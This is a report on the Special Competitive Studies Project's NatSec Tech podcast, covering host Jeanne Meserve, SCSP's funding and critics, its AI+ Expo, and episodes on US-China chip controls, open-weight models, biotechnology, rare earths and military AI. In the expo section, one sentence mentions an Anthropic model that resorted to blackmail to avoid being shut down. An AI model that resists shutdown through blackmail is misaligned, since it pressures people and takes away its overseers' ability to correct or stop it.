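# Jeanne Meserve's NatSec Tech podcast on AI and national security

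## Who makes NatSec Tech and how the show works

NatSec Tech is an interview podcast about technology and American national security, with artificial intelligence as its main subject. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington policy organisation, has published it since January 2023. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chairs SCSP and is its major funder. The host is Jeanne Meserve, a former correspondent and anchor for ABC News and CNN. In most episodes she talks to one guest for about half an hour. Guests have included an under secretary of commerce, who discussed export controls (government limits on selling certain goods abroad, in this case mainly advanced chips and the machines that make them), and the founder of Khan Academy, who discussed AI tutors.

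SCSP's *NatSec Tech* probably has a small audience. Its Apple listing shows 23 ratings, and although most listeners never rate anything, a widely heard show would have far more. The show deserves attention more for its guests than for its reach, since some have made US technology policy and others sell to the Pentagon. SCSP also has policy aims of its own.

### Jeanne Meserve

Meserve knew much of NatSec Tech's subject matter from her work as a reporter, long before SCSP existed. She covered the State Department for ABC News, with assignments in China, the Middle East and Europe, according to Middlebury College's *Jeanne Meserve*, a profile by the college where she earned her degree. At CNN she anchored coverage of the assassination of the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995 and of Princess Diana's death in 1997. She created the network's homeland security beat after the attacks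 of 11 September 2001, according to Space Symposium's *Jeanne Meserve*, and stayed on it until the tenth anniversary of the attacks, according to Middlebury College. The beat covered intelligence, cyber security, borders, aviation and ports, along with technology such as nuclear detection.

Meserve's best-documented awards are from her years at CNN. She was the first to report the devastating flooding in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. CNN's coverage of the storm won a Peabody Award, and the judges of that year's David Bloom Award gave her special recognition. She also won an Edward R. Murrow Award for reporting from Cuba on Elián González, the boy whose father in Cuba and relatives in Miami fought over his custody. The Copenhagen Democracy Summit's speaker biography, *Jeanne Meserve (Host and Moderator)*, also lists two Emmys but doesn't name the reports that won them.

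When Meserve left CNN, Adweek printed her farewell memo, which mentions Hurricane Irene and so dates from August 2011 or later. In it she said she would become a part-time senior fellow at George Washington University's Homeland Security Policy Institute, where she hoped to help solve the problems she had been reporting on. She has also moderated at the Munich Security Conference and the Halifax International Security Forum, and she coaches people for media interviews and congressional testimony.

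Meserve knows the security-conference world from the inside, which should help her ask informed questions. Unlike a newsroom, her publisher has a stake in many of the policies her guests discuss. The arguments in the episodes are the guests' own, and Meserve does not endorse export controls by asking an official about them.

### SCSP, its money and its critics

SCSP grew out of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary federal advisory body that Schmidt led from 2018 to 2021. The commission reviewed advances in AI and recommended policy to Congress and the president. When it ended, Schmidt founded SCSP with Ylli Bajraktari, who had been the commission's executive director and, before that, chief of staff to the national security adviser H. R. McMaster. In the Fortune report *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt’s AI Expo serves up visions of war*, Goldman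 (2025) describes SCSP as a subsidiary of the Schmidts' charitable foundation, the Eric & Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation.

A press release, SCSP's *Palantir, Accenture Federal Services, American Security Fund, Windsurf, and Arm Partner* (2025), calls the organisation non-partisan and gives its purpose as "strengthening America’s long-term competitiveness in artificial intelligence". The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Ready to Get Rich off Trump’s Defense Department* describes it more bluntly as committed to American victory in a technological race against China. Bajraktari, still president and chief executive in October 2026, described a tight race between the two countries at a Harvard forum that month, as did Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development*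 (2026), Sullivan added that the push to stay ahead should not come at the expense of safety.

Published criticism of SCSP is mostly aimed at Schmidt, and most of it concerns the commission. In *Playing Both Sides*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigns for privacy and civil liberties, Winters (2022) argued that Schmidt led a public body that called for much more federal spending on AI while he held stakes in companies that could profit from it. Winters's examples include Rebellion Defense, which builds AI for the military, and SandboxAQ, a spin-off from Google's parent company. The government withheld all 38 pages of Schmidt's financial disclosure from freedom-of-information requests.

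Winters also objected to the commission's secrecy. It opened its meetings and records only after EPIC sued and a court ordered it to. He criticizes SCSP as a "privatized version" of the commission. The difference matters in practice because the open-meetings and freedom-of-information laws that EPIC used apply to federal bodies, not to private non-profits like SCSP.

In October 2022 the broadcaster CNBC reported that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the commission, according to extracts in Slashdot's *Google’s Eric Schmidt Helped Write AI Laws Without Disclosing Investments*. People close to Schmidt told CNBC that he had disclosed them in a private filing to the government, and his spokesperson said that he had followed all rules and procedures. CNBC found no indication that he had broken the law or any ethics rule. The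 commission was by design a group of industry participants, according to a repost of CNBC's report, Stare Into The Lights My Pretties' *Google’s Eric Schmidt Helped Write AI Laws Without Disclosing Investments*. Its other members included Safra Catz of Oracle and Andy Jassy of Amazon.

That reply settles the legal point but not the ethical one. In Newsio's copy of a CNBC report, Shaub, an ethics expert at the Project on Government Oversight, says that a person steering the government's direction on AI should not be making AI investments while doing so. His objection applies even if Schmidt broke no rules. But the investments don't show that money drove the advice. Schmidt treats AI as central to national power, and a person who believes that would plausibly invest in AI companies and urge the government to buy from them. His dealings with China are harder to explain this way. The Tech Transparency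 Project, a watchdog group, says that he warned policymakers about China's AI industry while pursuing personal and business connections with it. The group cites a request for the commission's help in finding people for him to meet.

Schmidt kept some of these ties after SCSP began. In a disclosure to the U.S. House of Representatives (2023), he listed his SCSP directorship and named SandboxAQ, Rebellion Defense and the data firm Civis Analytics among the companies he served as a director, officer or adviser. None of these critics discusses the podcast or accuses him of choosing its guests. The more modest point for listeners is that when a guest urges the Pentagon to buy commercial software faster, the show's main backer may have an interest in a company that sells it.

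### Format, guests and subjects

The first episode came out on 4 January 2023. Meserve and her guest, Mac Thornberry, spent 26 minutes discussing how to connect national security with the American public. Thornberry is a former chairman of the House Armed Services Committee and sits on SCSP's board of advisers. The show's original description, on the page for SCSP's *NatSec Tech Episode One*, offers a conversation every two weeks on subjects such as AI in schools, export controls and "synthetic labor", meaning AI systems that do the work of employees. The newer description, in the feed for SCSP's *NatSec Tech* (2026), keeps synthetic labor and adds advanced manufacturing and "techno-economic" competition.

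SCSP advertises an episode on the first and third Wednesday of each month, but in spring 2026 episodes came out every second Wednesday. It also releases specials, such as one in February 2023 for the first anniversary of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Most episodes last between 23 and 36 minutes. The show was audio only until episode 100, on 15 April 2026, when SCSP began to put video on YouTube and Spotify. Meserve's guest was Keith Strier of the chip company AMD. On 13 May 2026 the show reached episode 102, an unusually short 18-minute interview with Pete Newell, a retired Army officer, about drones and slow military purchasing.

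SCSP writes a description of each episode, from one sentence to a couple of paragraphs long. The descriptions are useful for establishing who appeared and what the subject was. They are weaker evidence of what a guest argued, because SCSP chooses the points and also wants to attract listeners. For example, the description of episode 102 raises the question of whether the Pentagon is "just buying the wrong things faster", a phrase that may be Newell's or a copywriter's.

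The table compares guests on the first eight episodes with those on the five from March to May 2026, which gives some idea of the guest list and how it has changed. The count is this report's own, not SCSP's. It sorts each guest appearance by the guest's main role at the time, so Thornberry counts as one of SCSP's own people, and Newell, who now runs the company BMNT, counts under companies.

| Guest's main role | First eight episodes (2023) | Episodes 98–102 (2026) |
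|---|---|---|
| Official or officer, serving or former | 1 | 2 |
| Company | 3 | 2 |
| University, think tank or other non-profit | 5 | 2 |
| SCSP staff or adviser | 1 | 0 |

The entrepreneur Ramsay Brown made two of the three company appearances in the first column, in consecutive episodes. The numbers are too small for percentages, and nearly ninety episodes separate the two groups. Still, the thirteen episodes include only one serving official, Alan Estevez, then the under secretary of commerce responsible for export controls.

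The subjects changed more than the guests did. Four of the first eight episodes dealt with war or intelligence. One covered language models in national security, one covered Ukraine, and two covered what spies and private firms can learn from public information. The other four were about export controls, AI and work, AI in general, and, in Thornberry's episode, security and the public. In the 2026 group, three of the five episodes were about work and education. Sal Khan of Khan Academy discussed AI tutoring, the former governors Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb discussed retraining, and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson discussed a "Second Machine Age" that he expects to outpace the Industrial Revolution.

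SCSP's other projects probably explain part of that turn. Brynjolfsson belonged to a new task force on AI and the future of work that SCSP had set up with the chip company NVIDIA, and his episode's description mentions it. SCSP has used the show to present its own output in at least eight of 102 episodes. Seven episodes in autumn 2023 (20, 23 to 25 and 27 to 29) formed a series on SCSP's work on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. In SCSP's *Episode 46* (2024), Bajraktari himself was the guest and presented a new SCSP report, *Vision for Competitiveness*. Most episodes do something else, but in these eight the publisher was also the subject, so a listener can expect less pushback than in an interview with an outsider.

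### The AI+ Expo

Some episodes come from the AI+ Expo, a free exhibition and conference in Washington that is SCSP's largest public event. Meserve recorded episodes live at the first Expo, in May 2024, and SCSP announced six more live recordings for the second, on 2–4 June 2025. The spring 2026 conversations with Khan and with Raimondo and Holcomb took place at the AI+ Education Summit.

More than 11,000 people had registered for the first expo by its opening day in 2024, The Washington Times (2024) reported, and the headliners came from the CIA, the National Security Agency, the Pentagon and Congress. SCSP now advertises more than 18,000 registered attendees and over 200 exhibitors. Admission is free for visitors, and SCSP's *Exhibit in 2027* lists booths from $2,200 for a start-up to $50,500 for the largest stand.

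Sponsors pay as well, and some of them also supply the podcast's guests. Palantir, which sells data software to the military and other government agencies, was the expo's lead sponsor in 2024. NewsUSA's *AI Expo for National Competitiveness Announces Key Sponsor* (2024) names eight others, four of which (Booz Allen, Datenna, Strider and With Honor) have had guests on NatSec Tech. In 2025 the lead sponsor was Rhombus Power, which sells prediction software to the Pentagon, and The New Republic quotes claims about the software's accuracy that its chief executive made on an SCSP podcast two months earlier. None of this proves that sponsors buy interviews. Strider's Greg Levesque was on the show more than a year before the expo existed, and a show about defence technology would want many of these people anyway. But SCSP takes money from companies whose executives it also puts on air, and a listener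 should know that when a guest describes what the Pentagon needs.

Press accounts of the 2025 expo describe it as a kind of fair. The Wire China called it America's "own military-civil fusion fair", a dig, since military-civil fusion is Beijing's name for using civilian technology for its armed forces. Goldman compared it to a county fair with Lockheed Martin demonstrations. In his keynote, Schmidt imagined a military built from scratch around networked drones, said companies at the show wanted to build it, and asked for "a small amount of the government's money" to go to that industry. The Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, told companies at a speaker series alongside the expo, "Please, become rich off selling to the United States Army."

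There was also dissent at the event. The International Committee of the Red Cross had a booth about whether AI makes wars better or worse, and protesters from the anti-war group Code Pink interrupted several talks, including Schmidt's. *Palantir removes journalists watching demonstration* (Roush, 2025), a summary of a Wired story, says Palantir staff threatened to call the police on a Wired journalist at their booth and had conference security remove at least three others. One of those removed, the activist journalist Jack Poulson, also blames SCSP. In *Google-affiliated military AI expo cracks down on journalists amid Code Pink disruptions*, he writes that SCSP treated any filming without explicit permission as a breach of its rules, and that its staff later kept him away from the stage during McMaster's keynote. Poulson is openly hostile to the event, but Wired also reported the removals.

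The talk at the expo bears more directly on the podcast. A second piece, *Big AI isn’t just lobbying Washington—it’s joining it* (Goldman, 2025), describes several days in Washington at the expo and an industry gala. Goldman found that people talked more about technological supremacy than about jobs and productivity, with the race against China "front and center". She heard no one mention copyright or worry about a new Anthropic model that had resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. One reporter cannot hear hundreds of speakers, so her account is evidence only of what was emphasized.

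By May 2026 the emphasis had shifted to jobs, at least in one local report. WTOP's *Inside DC’s AI expo, industry leaders discuss same fears held by many* (2026) describes jobs as a frequent topic on the expo's stages, as they had been on the podcast that spring. The defence contractors were still there, and SCSP's *Insights at the AI+ Expo* lists some of Meserve's guests as speakers, including Strier, Thornberry and Datenna's chief executive, Jaap van Etten.

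## Episodes on competition with China, from chips to biotechnology

China comes up on NatSec Tech even in episodes about shipbuilding and Pentagon purchasing. In episodes devoted to China, the guests mostly talk about dependence. China needs advanced chips that the United States and its allies control, while American industry needs Chinese magnets and drug manufacturing. Guests usually advise Washington to exploit China's dependence and reduce America's own.

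The guests' books, reports and other interviews explain their arguments better than SCSP's short descriptions do, but they don't prove what the guests told Meserve.

### Chips and the chokepoint

Chris Miller, a historian at Tufts University, was the guest on episode 9 in April 2023. The year before, he had published *Chip War*, a history of the semiconductor industry. In it, he argues that military and economic power now depend on computing power, and that surprisingly few companies supply it.

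Making an advanced AI chip takes many steps, and very few companies can do some of them. American firms such as Nvidia and AMD design the chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of them. TSMC prints the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes. ASML relies on a light source that it builds in California.

Washington therefore has a chokepoint, a step that every advanced chip must pass through and that a few friendly firms control. Under American law, even a foreign factory can need a US licence to make certain chips for Chinese customers if it uses American machines or software. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of both the best AI chips and the machines for making them. Neither restriction would do much alone, because China could get around a ban on chips by buying the machines to make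 its own, and a ban on machines would still let it buy the chips.

SCSP was close to this policy from the start. Three weeks before the controls came out, Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, told an SCSP summit that America should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. The earlier aim was to stay a couple of generations ahead. *Microchips Are the New Oil, With Chris Miller* (2023), an interview by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, lists that speech alongside Miller's book. Alan Estevez, whose office at the Commerce Department ran the controls, appeared on NatSec Tech four weeks before Miller did.

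The concentration that gives Washington its power also endangers it, since a war over Taiwan would cut off America's chips too. Congress responded in 2022 with about $52 billion for the domestic chip industry. In CSIS's *Semiconductors and Geopolitics with Chip War Author Dr. Chris Miller*, Miller argues that the United States can bring home only so much chipmaking, despite the subsidies and the rhetoric.

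The main worry about export controls is that China will learn to do without American chips. James Lindsay discusses this with Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, in the council's *Are We Ready?*. McGuire has argued elsewhere that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia and that the controls should stay.

Events in 2026 gave both sides some support. In January the Commerce Department's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) loosened the policy by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but no longer the company's best, and for equivalent chips. In July a Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China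 remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*.

By then Beijing was also limiting purchases. Analysts quoted by Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, expected it to let companies buy some H200s to ease a shortage of chips for training models, while still aiming for self-sufficiency. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, the US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. Chinese-made chips already led the domestic market. In November Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China despite having US approval, according to a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

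Washington was meanwhile closing a gap that let Chinese companies rent time in foreign data centres on chips they could not import. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* summarizes guidance issued in May, which reminded exporters that Chinese-owned companies need licences wherever they are. On 16 November the Commerce Department added a rule on overseas data centres. According to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), the department also requires licences for advanced chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk that buyers will pass the chips on.

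CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) links the rule's timing to Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's chief executive the week before. Johnson cites reports that a business associate of Huang's helped broker $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and the company Megaspeed, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that the rule took effect on 19 November and that companies with sales under way have 90 days to get licences.

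Miller's description of the chokepoint has held up well. Four years after the controls began, Chinese companies still wanted an ageing Nvidia chip badly enough for Beijing to make exceptions. The critics were also right that China would build up its own industry, but it had been trying to do that since at least 2015, and it is hard to say how much the controls sped it up.

### Open-weight models

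Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, discussed open source and the AI race with Meserve in December 2024 (episode 65). Nine days earlier he had covered similar ground with the legal publication Lawfare, in Frazier, Xu and Patja's *Kevin Xu on the State of the AI Arms Race* (2024). In Lawfare's transcript he puts China "a year to maybe a year and a half" behind the best American models and adds that the gap keeps shifting. His interviewer, Kevin Frazier, wanted to dispel the myth that Chinese AI amounts to stealing Meta's Llama. Llama is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run its trained parameters without stealing them.

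Open-weight models are hard to control with a policy built on chokepoints, because customs officers can stop a chip but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Chinese developers can build on American open models, but Washington now worries more that developers in the rest of the world may build on Chinese ones if American companies keep their best models closed and Chinese companies give theirs away. A government can try to restrict open models or encourage its own companies to publish better ones, but SCSP's short description of the episode mentions no remedy.

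Xu's estimate of the gap looked too long within weeks. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1, which had come out in preview four months earlier. By July 2026 the focus of the rivalry was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The summary of Chan's *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI*, a Brookings Institution podcast, puts Chinese models at about 90% of the capabilities of American ones, at lower prices, though this is a rough figure with no benchmark given. Xu still chose a good subject, since open models became one of the main ways China competes.

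American AI companies want the US government to act against distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has floated sanctions over it, according to Trivium China, a research firm that follows Chinese policy.

Kendra Schaefer, who leads Trivium's technology research, explained Beijing's perspective on Meserve's podcast in 2023 (episode 17). In her firm's discussion of Kimi K3, she describes a government trying to balance the competitiveness of its models, their security risks and its control over them. China's commerce ministry has reportedly talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about export controls that could change how they release model weights. A government that cared only about overtaking America would have little reason to discuss such controls. Schaefer's work helps correct the impression left by episodes that present China only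 as a threat.

### Biotechnology

Caitlin Frazer, executive director of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, came on the show in April 2025 (episode 74). The commission, which Congress set up, had just published *Charting the Future of Biotechnology*. The report argues that China has made biotechnology a strategic priority for twenty years and is fast approaching dominance, and that the United States has about three years to respond.

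Much of the weakness they describe is in manufacturing. American biotech start-ups often hire Chinese contractors to run experiments and produce drugs, because the contractors are cheap and quick. In a 2024 survey of 124 biotech companies by BIO, the industry's trade association, 79% had at least one contract or product with a Chinese manufacturer. In a crisis Beijing could withhold those services, and American companies would need years to replace them. The fear also extends to biological data and to the industrial uses of engineered organisms, such as making chemicals and materials. (Biological weapons are a separate subject, which the show covers in its episodes on AI risk.)

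The commission asked Congress for at least $15 billion over five years, a coordinating office in the White House, simpler regulation, and limits on federal business with companies that use certain Chinese suppliers. Congress adopted a version of the supplier limits in December 2025. The survey makes the dependence believable, but the three-year deadline is harder to assess because "dominance" in biotechnology has no agreed measure. In 2028, people will probably still disagree about whether America met the deadline.

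SCSP was not a neutral host, because Schmidt was one of the commissioners and the next episode (75) was a recording of him talking about AI and biotechnology at SCSP's summit. BIO's members would also gain from much of the federal money, though the supplier limits would hurt those that rely on Chinese contractors.

### Rare earth magnets

In episode 77 (May 2025), Meserve interviewed Nadia Schadlow, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, and John Maslin, chief executive of the magnet maker Vulcan Elements. They discussed China's near-monopoly on the strong permanent magnets used in phones, electric cars, F-35 fighters and submarines.

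Rare earths are a group of metals that are not especially rare in the ground, but they are difficult to separate from one another, turn into metal and alloy, and press into magnets. In 2024, China mined 59% of the world's rare earths, refined 91% and made 94% of rare earth magnets, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in The Wire China's *The Magnet Makers*. New mines in America or Australia would therefore not end the dependence on China, because the ore would still have to go there to be refined.

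The evidence for dependence on China is stronger for rare earths than for biotechnology, because China had used its leverage only weeks before the episode. In April 2025, after new American tariffs, it put export controls on seven rare earth elements. The following month, Ford stopped production at a Chicago plant for a week because it was short of rare earth magnets.

Schadlow and Maslin discussed building an independent American supply chain. Private companies struggle to do this alone because Chinese producers can cut prices until a new competitor fails. The US government has therefore begun to fund such efforts, and in July 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in the mining company MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price. Tom Moerenhout, who studies critical minerals at Columbia University, backs this kind of public investment but warns in Resources for the Future's *An Unprecedented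 Investment in US Rare Earth Elements, with Tom Moerenhout* that some of the money "is going to be lost forever".

Maslin, a former Navy supply officer, has a direct interest in the remedy. In November 2025 the government announced a $620 million Pentagon loan to his company, Vulcan. He has made the same case on Building the Base, another defence podcast, and he also made it when Vulcan raised $65 million from investors, according to Sourcery's *Altimeter Leads $65M Series A in the Rarest Company On Earth*. His commercial interest is a reason to look elsewhere for advice on how much to spend and on whom, but it doesn't make the figures wrong, and the agency that compiled them has no stake in Vulcan.

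### Investment, hacking and sovereignty

Andrew King directs Future Union, a group that wants American business to side with democracies. In episode 90 (November 2025), he argued that American companies and investors fund Chinese innovation, sometimes without knowing it, and so undercut their own country's security. Investors can be unaware because they often invest indirectly. For example, a pension fund or university puts money into a venture fund, which buys shares in a Chinese start-up whose technology later reaches the army. The start-up also gets advice and contacts.

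A House committee reported in 2024 that five American venture firms had put more than $3 billion into Chinese companies in sensitive technologies. Since January 2025 the Treasury has barred some American investments in Chinese chips, quantum technology and AI, and required investors to report others. King is right that American money went to these companies, but it is less clear that cutting it off now does China much harm, because the Chinese state and Chinese investors can replace most of the cash, though perhaps not the American investors' contacts.

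Enforcing rules like these depends on knowing who owns the companies involved. Jaap van Etten's company Datenna, a sponsor of SCSP's 2024 expo, tries to trace ownership and links between Chinese firms and the military using public information. He discussed this work with Meserve in July 2025 (episode 81). The November 2026 chip rule requires data centres and exporters to check for direct or indirect ownership by people in restricted countries. Datenna sells this kind of research, so tighter rules are good for its business.

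Rob Joyce's episode covers a more immediate threat. Joyce, a former head of cyber security at the National Security Agency, came on in February 2025 (episode 68) to discuss Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, Microsoft's names for two Chinese hacking groups. Volt Typhoon got into the networks of American utilities and other infrastructure, apparently so that it could disrupt them in a war. Salt Typhoon broke into phone companies to spy. Joyce also discussed routers made by TP-Link, a company founded in China, and a month later he urged Congress to act against them. TP-Link denies that its products are a security threat.

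In April 2026, Keith Strier, a senior vice-president at AMD, discussed countries other than the United States and China (episode 100). SCSP summarized his theme as a shift to "AI as a matter of sovereignty", the idea that a country should control the computing power and models it relies on. The idea appeals to governments that don't want to depend on Washington or Beijing, and to AMD, which sells chips for national data centres. The new licences for Malaysia, Brazil and the other three countries will make some of those sales harder.

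The show has extended the same concern to technologies that are further from the market. Episode 21, in autumn 2023, covered quantum technology, which uses the physics of very small particles for computing and sensing. Three episodes in February and March 2025 (69 to 71) promoted the work of SCSP's own commission on fusion energy, whose preliminary report is titled *Fusion Power: Enabling 21st Century American Dominance*. The guests included Bob Mumgaard, the head of Commonwealth Fusion Systems, and David Kirtley, the head of Helion. Both companies develop fusion power and could gain from more public support for it.

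### Is it a race?

Many of these episodes frame AI chiefly as a race between the United States and China that one side will win. The host of the German Marshall Fund's *Chip Wars Revisited*, another interview with Miller, opens with a strong version of this framing, claiming that whoever controls chips "controls the future of military and economic power".

The slogan has a good argument behind it. AI improves weapons, intelligence work, industry and research at the same time, and it increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI, so a small lead could grow into a large one. China's government announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, and it has shown with magnets that it will use an advantage. If America chose not to compete, it might have to negotiate over chips and AI from the same weak position it was in over magnets in 2025.

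Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argue in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that the language of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it makes governments less willing to deliberate and cooperate. If governments do race, they have a reason to cut corners on safety, and any winner may hold more power than anyone should.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a simple mathematical model of how competition affects safety. Each team has a level of capability and chooses how much caution to take. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus caution wins. A disaster is more likely the less careful the winner was. When teams are close together, each is tempted to drop some caution to get ahead. The risk can also rise when teams know more about each other's progress, an uncomfortable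 result for people who want to track China's AI closely.

Supporters of the race framing reply that a clear lead makes caution possible. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a comfortable American lead would leave time to solve safety problems, while a close contest would not. In the model, a team far ahead can be careful and still win, which partly supports him. But the argument holds only if the lead is large and the leader is willing to use it to work on safety. Chan's summary suggests that Chinese open models are close behind, so a large lead looks doubtful, and no export control can guarantee that the leader would use one for safety.

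Even Schmidt has argued for limits on the race. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), he, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang warned that an American bid for sole control of superintelligent AI would invite sabotage by China. The race framing also fits some of the show's subjects poorly. Being ahead of China may matter a great deal in advanced AI, but with magnets and drug manufacturing, America only needs enough supply of its own, or from friendly countries, that nobody can cut it off.

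## Episodes on military and intelligence use of AI

Guests from the armed forces and intelligence agencies complain more about the US government than about China. They think useful technology already exists, often in commercial companies, but the government takes too long to buy it and learn to use it. The evidence for this is much stronger for drones than for crisis forecasting or weapons that choose targets.

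### The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center

Jack Shanahan and then Michael Groen ran the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Pentagon's first central office for AI. Shanahan, an Air Force general, retired in 2020 after a 36-year career, according to an ITIF interview, and Groen, a Marine, took over that autumn. They appeared together on NatSec Tech in August 2023 (episode 18, *Jack Shanahan and Michael Groen*), more than a year after the centre had ceased to exist. The episode's short description lists the centre and innovation at the Pentagon as their subjects but doesn't include their arguments.

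Shanahan had earlier led Project Maven, which began using image recognition in 2017 to pick out vehicles and people in drone video, because analysts could not watch all of it. After its employees protested, Google decided not to renew its Maven contract. The Pentagon set up the centre in 2018 to spread AI through the rest of the department. It began with a few projects of its own, such as predicting when helicopter parts would fail and mapping wildfires from the air.

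The centre was too small to write software for an organisation of about three million people, so under Groen it concentrated on helping the armed services build their own. It offered them shared computing, contracts and advice. Jane Pinelis, former chief of its testing and evaluation branch, is the guest in Lawfare's *How Can the Pentagon Trust AI*.

In 2022 the centre became part of a new Chief Digital and AI Office, as DefenseScoop's *Jack Shanahan* mentions. The centre had needed data that other offices owned, and the merger addressed this by putting its successor in charge of data as well as AI. Adoption had been slow partly because of this lack of control over data, which more enthusiasm for AI would not have fixed.

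### Forecasting a crisis

In May 2025 (episode 76), Nandita Balakrishnan and Anna Knack discussed what AI could add to strategic warning, which means telling leaders early that a coup, an invasion or another shock may be coming. Balakrishnan is SCSP's director for intelligence and once wrote for the President's Daily Brief as a CIA analyst, according to the Defense Writers Group's *“Applying AI to Strategic Warning” discussion* (2025). Knack works at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI.

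Their episode presented *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025), a study that their two organisations had just published. It found no AI system that could consistently predict where the next crisis would break out. The tools it reviewed are less specific the further ahead they forecast. Some score a country's risk of instability up to two years ahead, while those that predict the location of an event rarely look further than a week. The long-range scores can also repeat what most policymakers already know, such as that Niger is less stable than Denmark.

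The study divides a crisis into parts that software can track. In Egypt, where the price of subsidized bread affects stability, the process might go like this:

1. Analysts record the country's conditions, such as its dependence on bread subsidies, and software follows the trends, such as prices, troop movements and public anger.
2. Models compare these trends with past crises and alert an analyst when the pattern becomes unusual.
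3. A trigger occurs, perhaps a protest. The system quickly sets out what might follow, from a quiet end to a military takeover, and how each outcome would affect neighbouring countries.
4. The analyst checks the sources, compares models that disagree and decides what to tell policymakers.

Balakrishnan and colleagues compare this to watching the tinder and kindling for a forest fire. Analysts could predict the fire's path without knowing when someone will strike the match. Episode 39 dealt with a more modest version of the same idea, in which AI helps analysts with the reading but they still make the judgments.

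Building the full system would take three phases. Agencies would first collect and label data on tens of thousands of past conflicts and near-conflicts, since most collections now hold dozens or hundreds of examples. Next, government and industry would build many separate models, some on public data and some on secret data. At this stage, even a wrong model could be useful if it gave the analyst something to think about. The last phase would be a single simulation that runs a possible crisis tens of thousands of times. Rough guesses based on new military space organisations put the cost of the second phase alone at $220 million or more to set up an agency of over 1,200 people, and at least $240 million a year to run it.

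The study acknowledges two limits: wars and coups are rare and their records are patchy, and they also depend on individuals. No model would have been tracking the Tunisian fruit seller whose self-immolation set off the Arab Spring. AI models have become far more capable since 2025, which should help with reading reports and imagining scenarios, but less with these two problems. Even a very good model can't learn from records that nobody kept or read a decision that a leader hasn't made yet.

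Because wars are rare, false alarms can also outnumber correct ones. Suppose that 2 of 100 countries will go to war this year, and that a system predicts 90% of wars but also raises an alarm for 10% of peaceful countries. It will produce about two correct alarms and ten false ones. That is a good reason to test models on crises that died down as well as on Pearl Harbor and 9/11, as the study recommends.

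It also means that one famous success proves little. The study cites Rhombus Power's "reportedly accurate" predictions of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and two months later Rhombus was the lead sponsor of SCSP's expo. Tech and Social Cohesion's *AI can predict war. But will we act in time?* repeats the claim that Rhombus forecast the invasion four months ahead with 80% certainty. Judging the software would also require seeing the forecasts it got wrong.

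An early alarm can also do harm. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, says stability may suffer if "warning" comes faster than "understanding", and uses China's 2024 exercises around Taiwan as its example. A system might detect unusual ship movements long before anyone knows whether they are a drill. Balakrishnan and her co-authors worry about the opposite reaction, that leaders with more time will put off dealing with the problem. Both risks seem plausible, and both are reasons to keep the analyst involved, as their study does.

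### Buying weapons

Steve Blank, a former Silicon Valley entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, appeared in January 2026 (episode 94) to discuss acquisition, the process by which a defence department decides what it needs and buys it. In November 2025 Pete Hegseth, whose department now uses the name Department of War, announced a plan to speed up acquisition. SCSP summarizes the change as a shift from requirements to problem-solving, with managers in charge of whole portfolios.

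Defence against drones shows the difference. Suppose a brigade is losing trucks to small drones. Under the old system, officers write a requirement for something like a jammer that blocks certain radio frequencies at five kilometres. Committees review it, the officers wait for funding from a budget that takes about two years to prepare and pass, and a programme office buys exactly that jammer. Meanwhile, the enemy starts guiding its drones through fibre-optic cables, as both sides have done in Ukraine. The office has met its requirement with a jammer that can't stop those drones.

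A team that starts from the problem goes to the brigade and finds out how the drones reach the trucks. The solution might include jammers, but also nets, shotguns, interceptor drones or different routes. A manager responsible for all of these can try several, drop the ones that fail and put the money into the ones that work.

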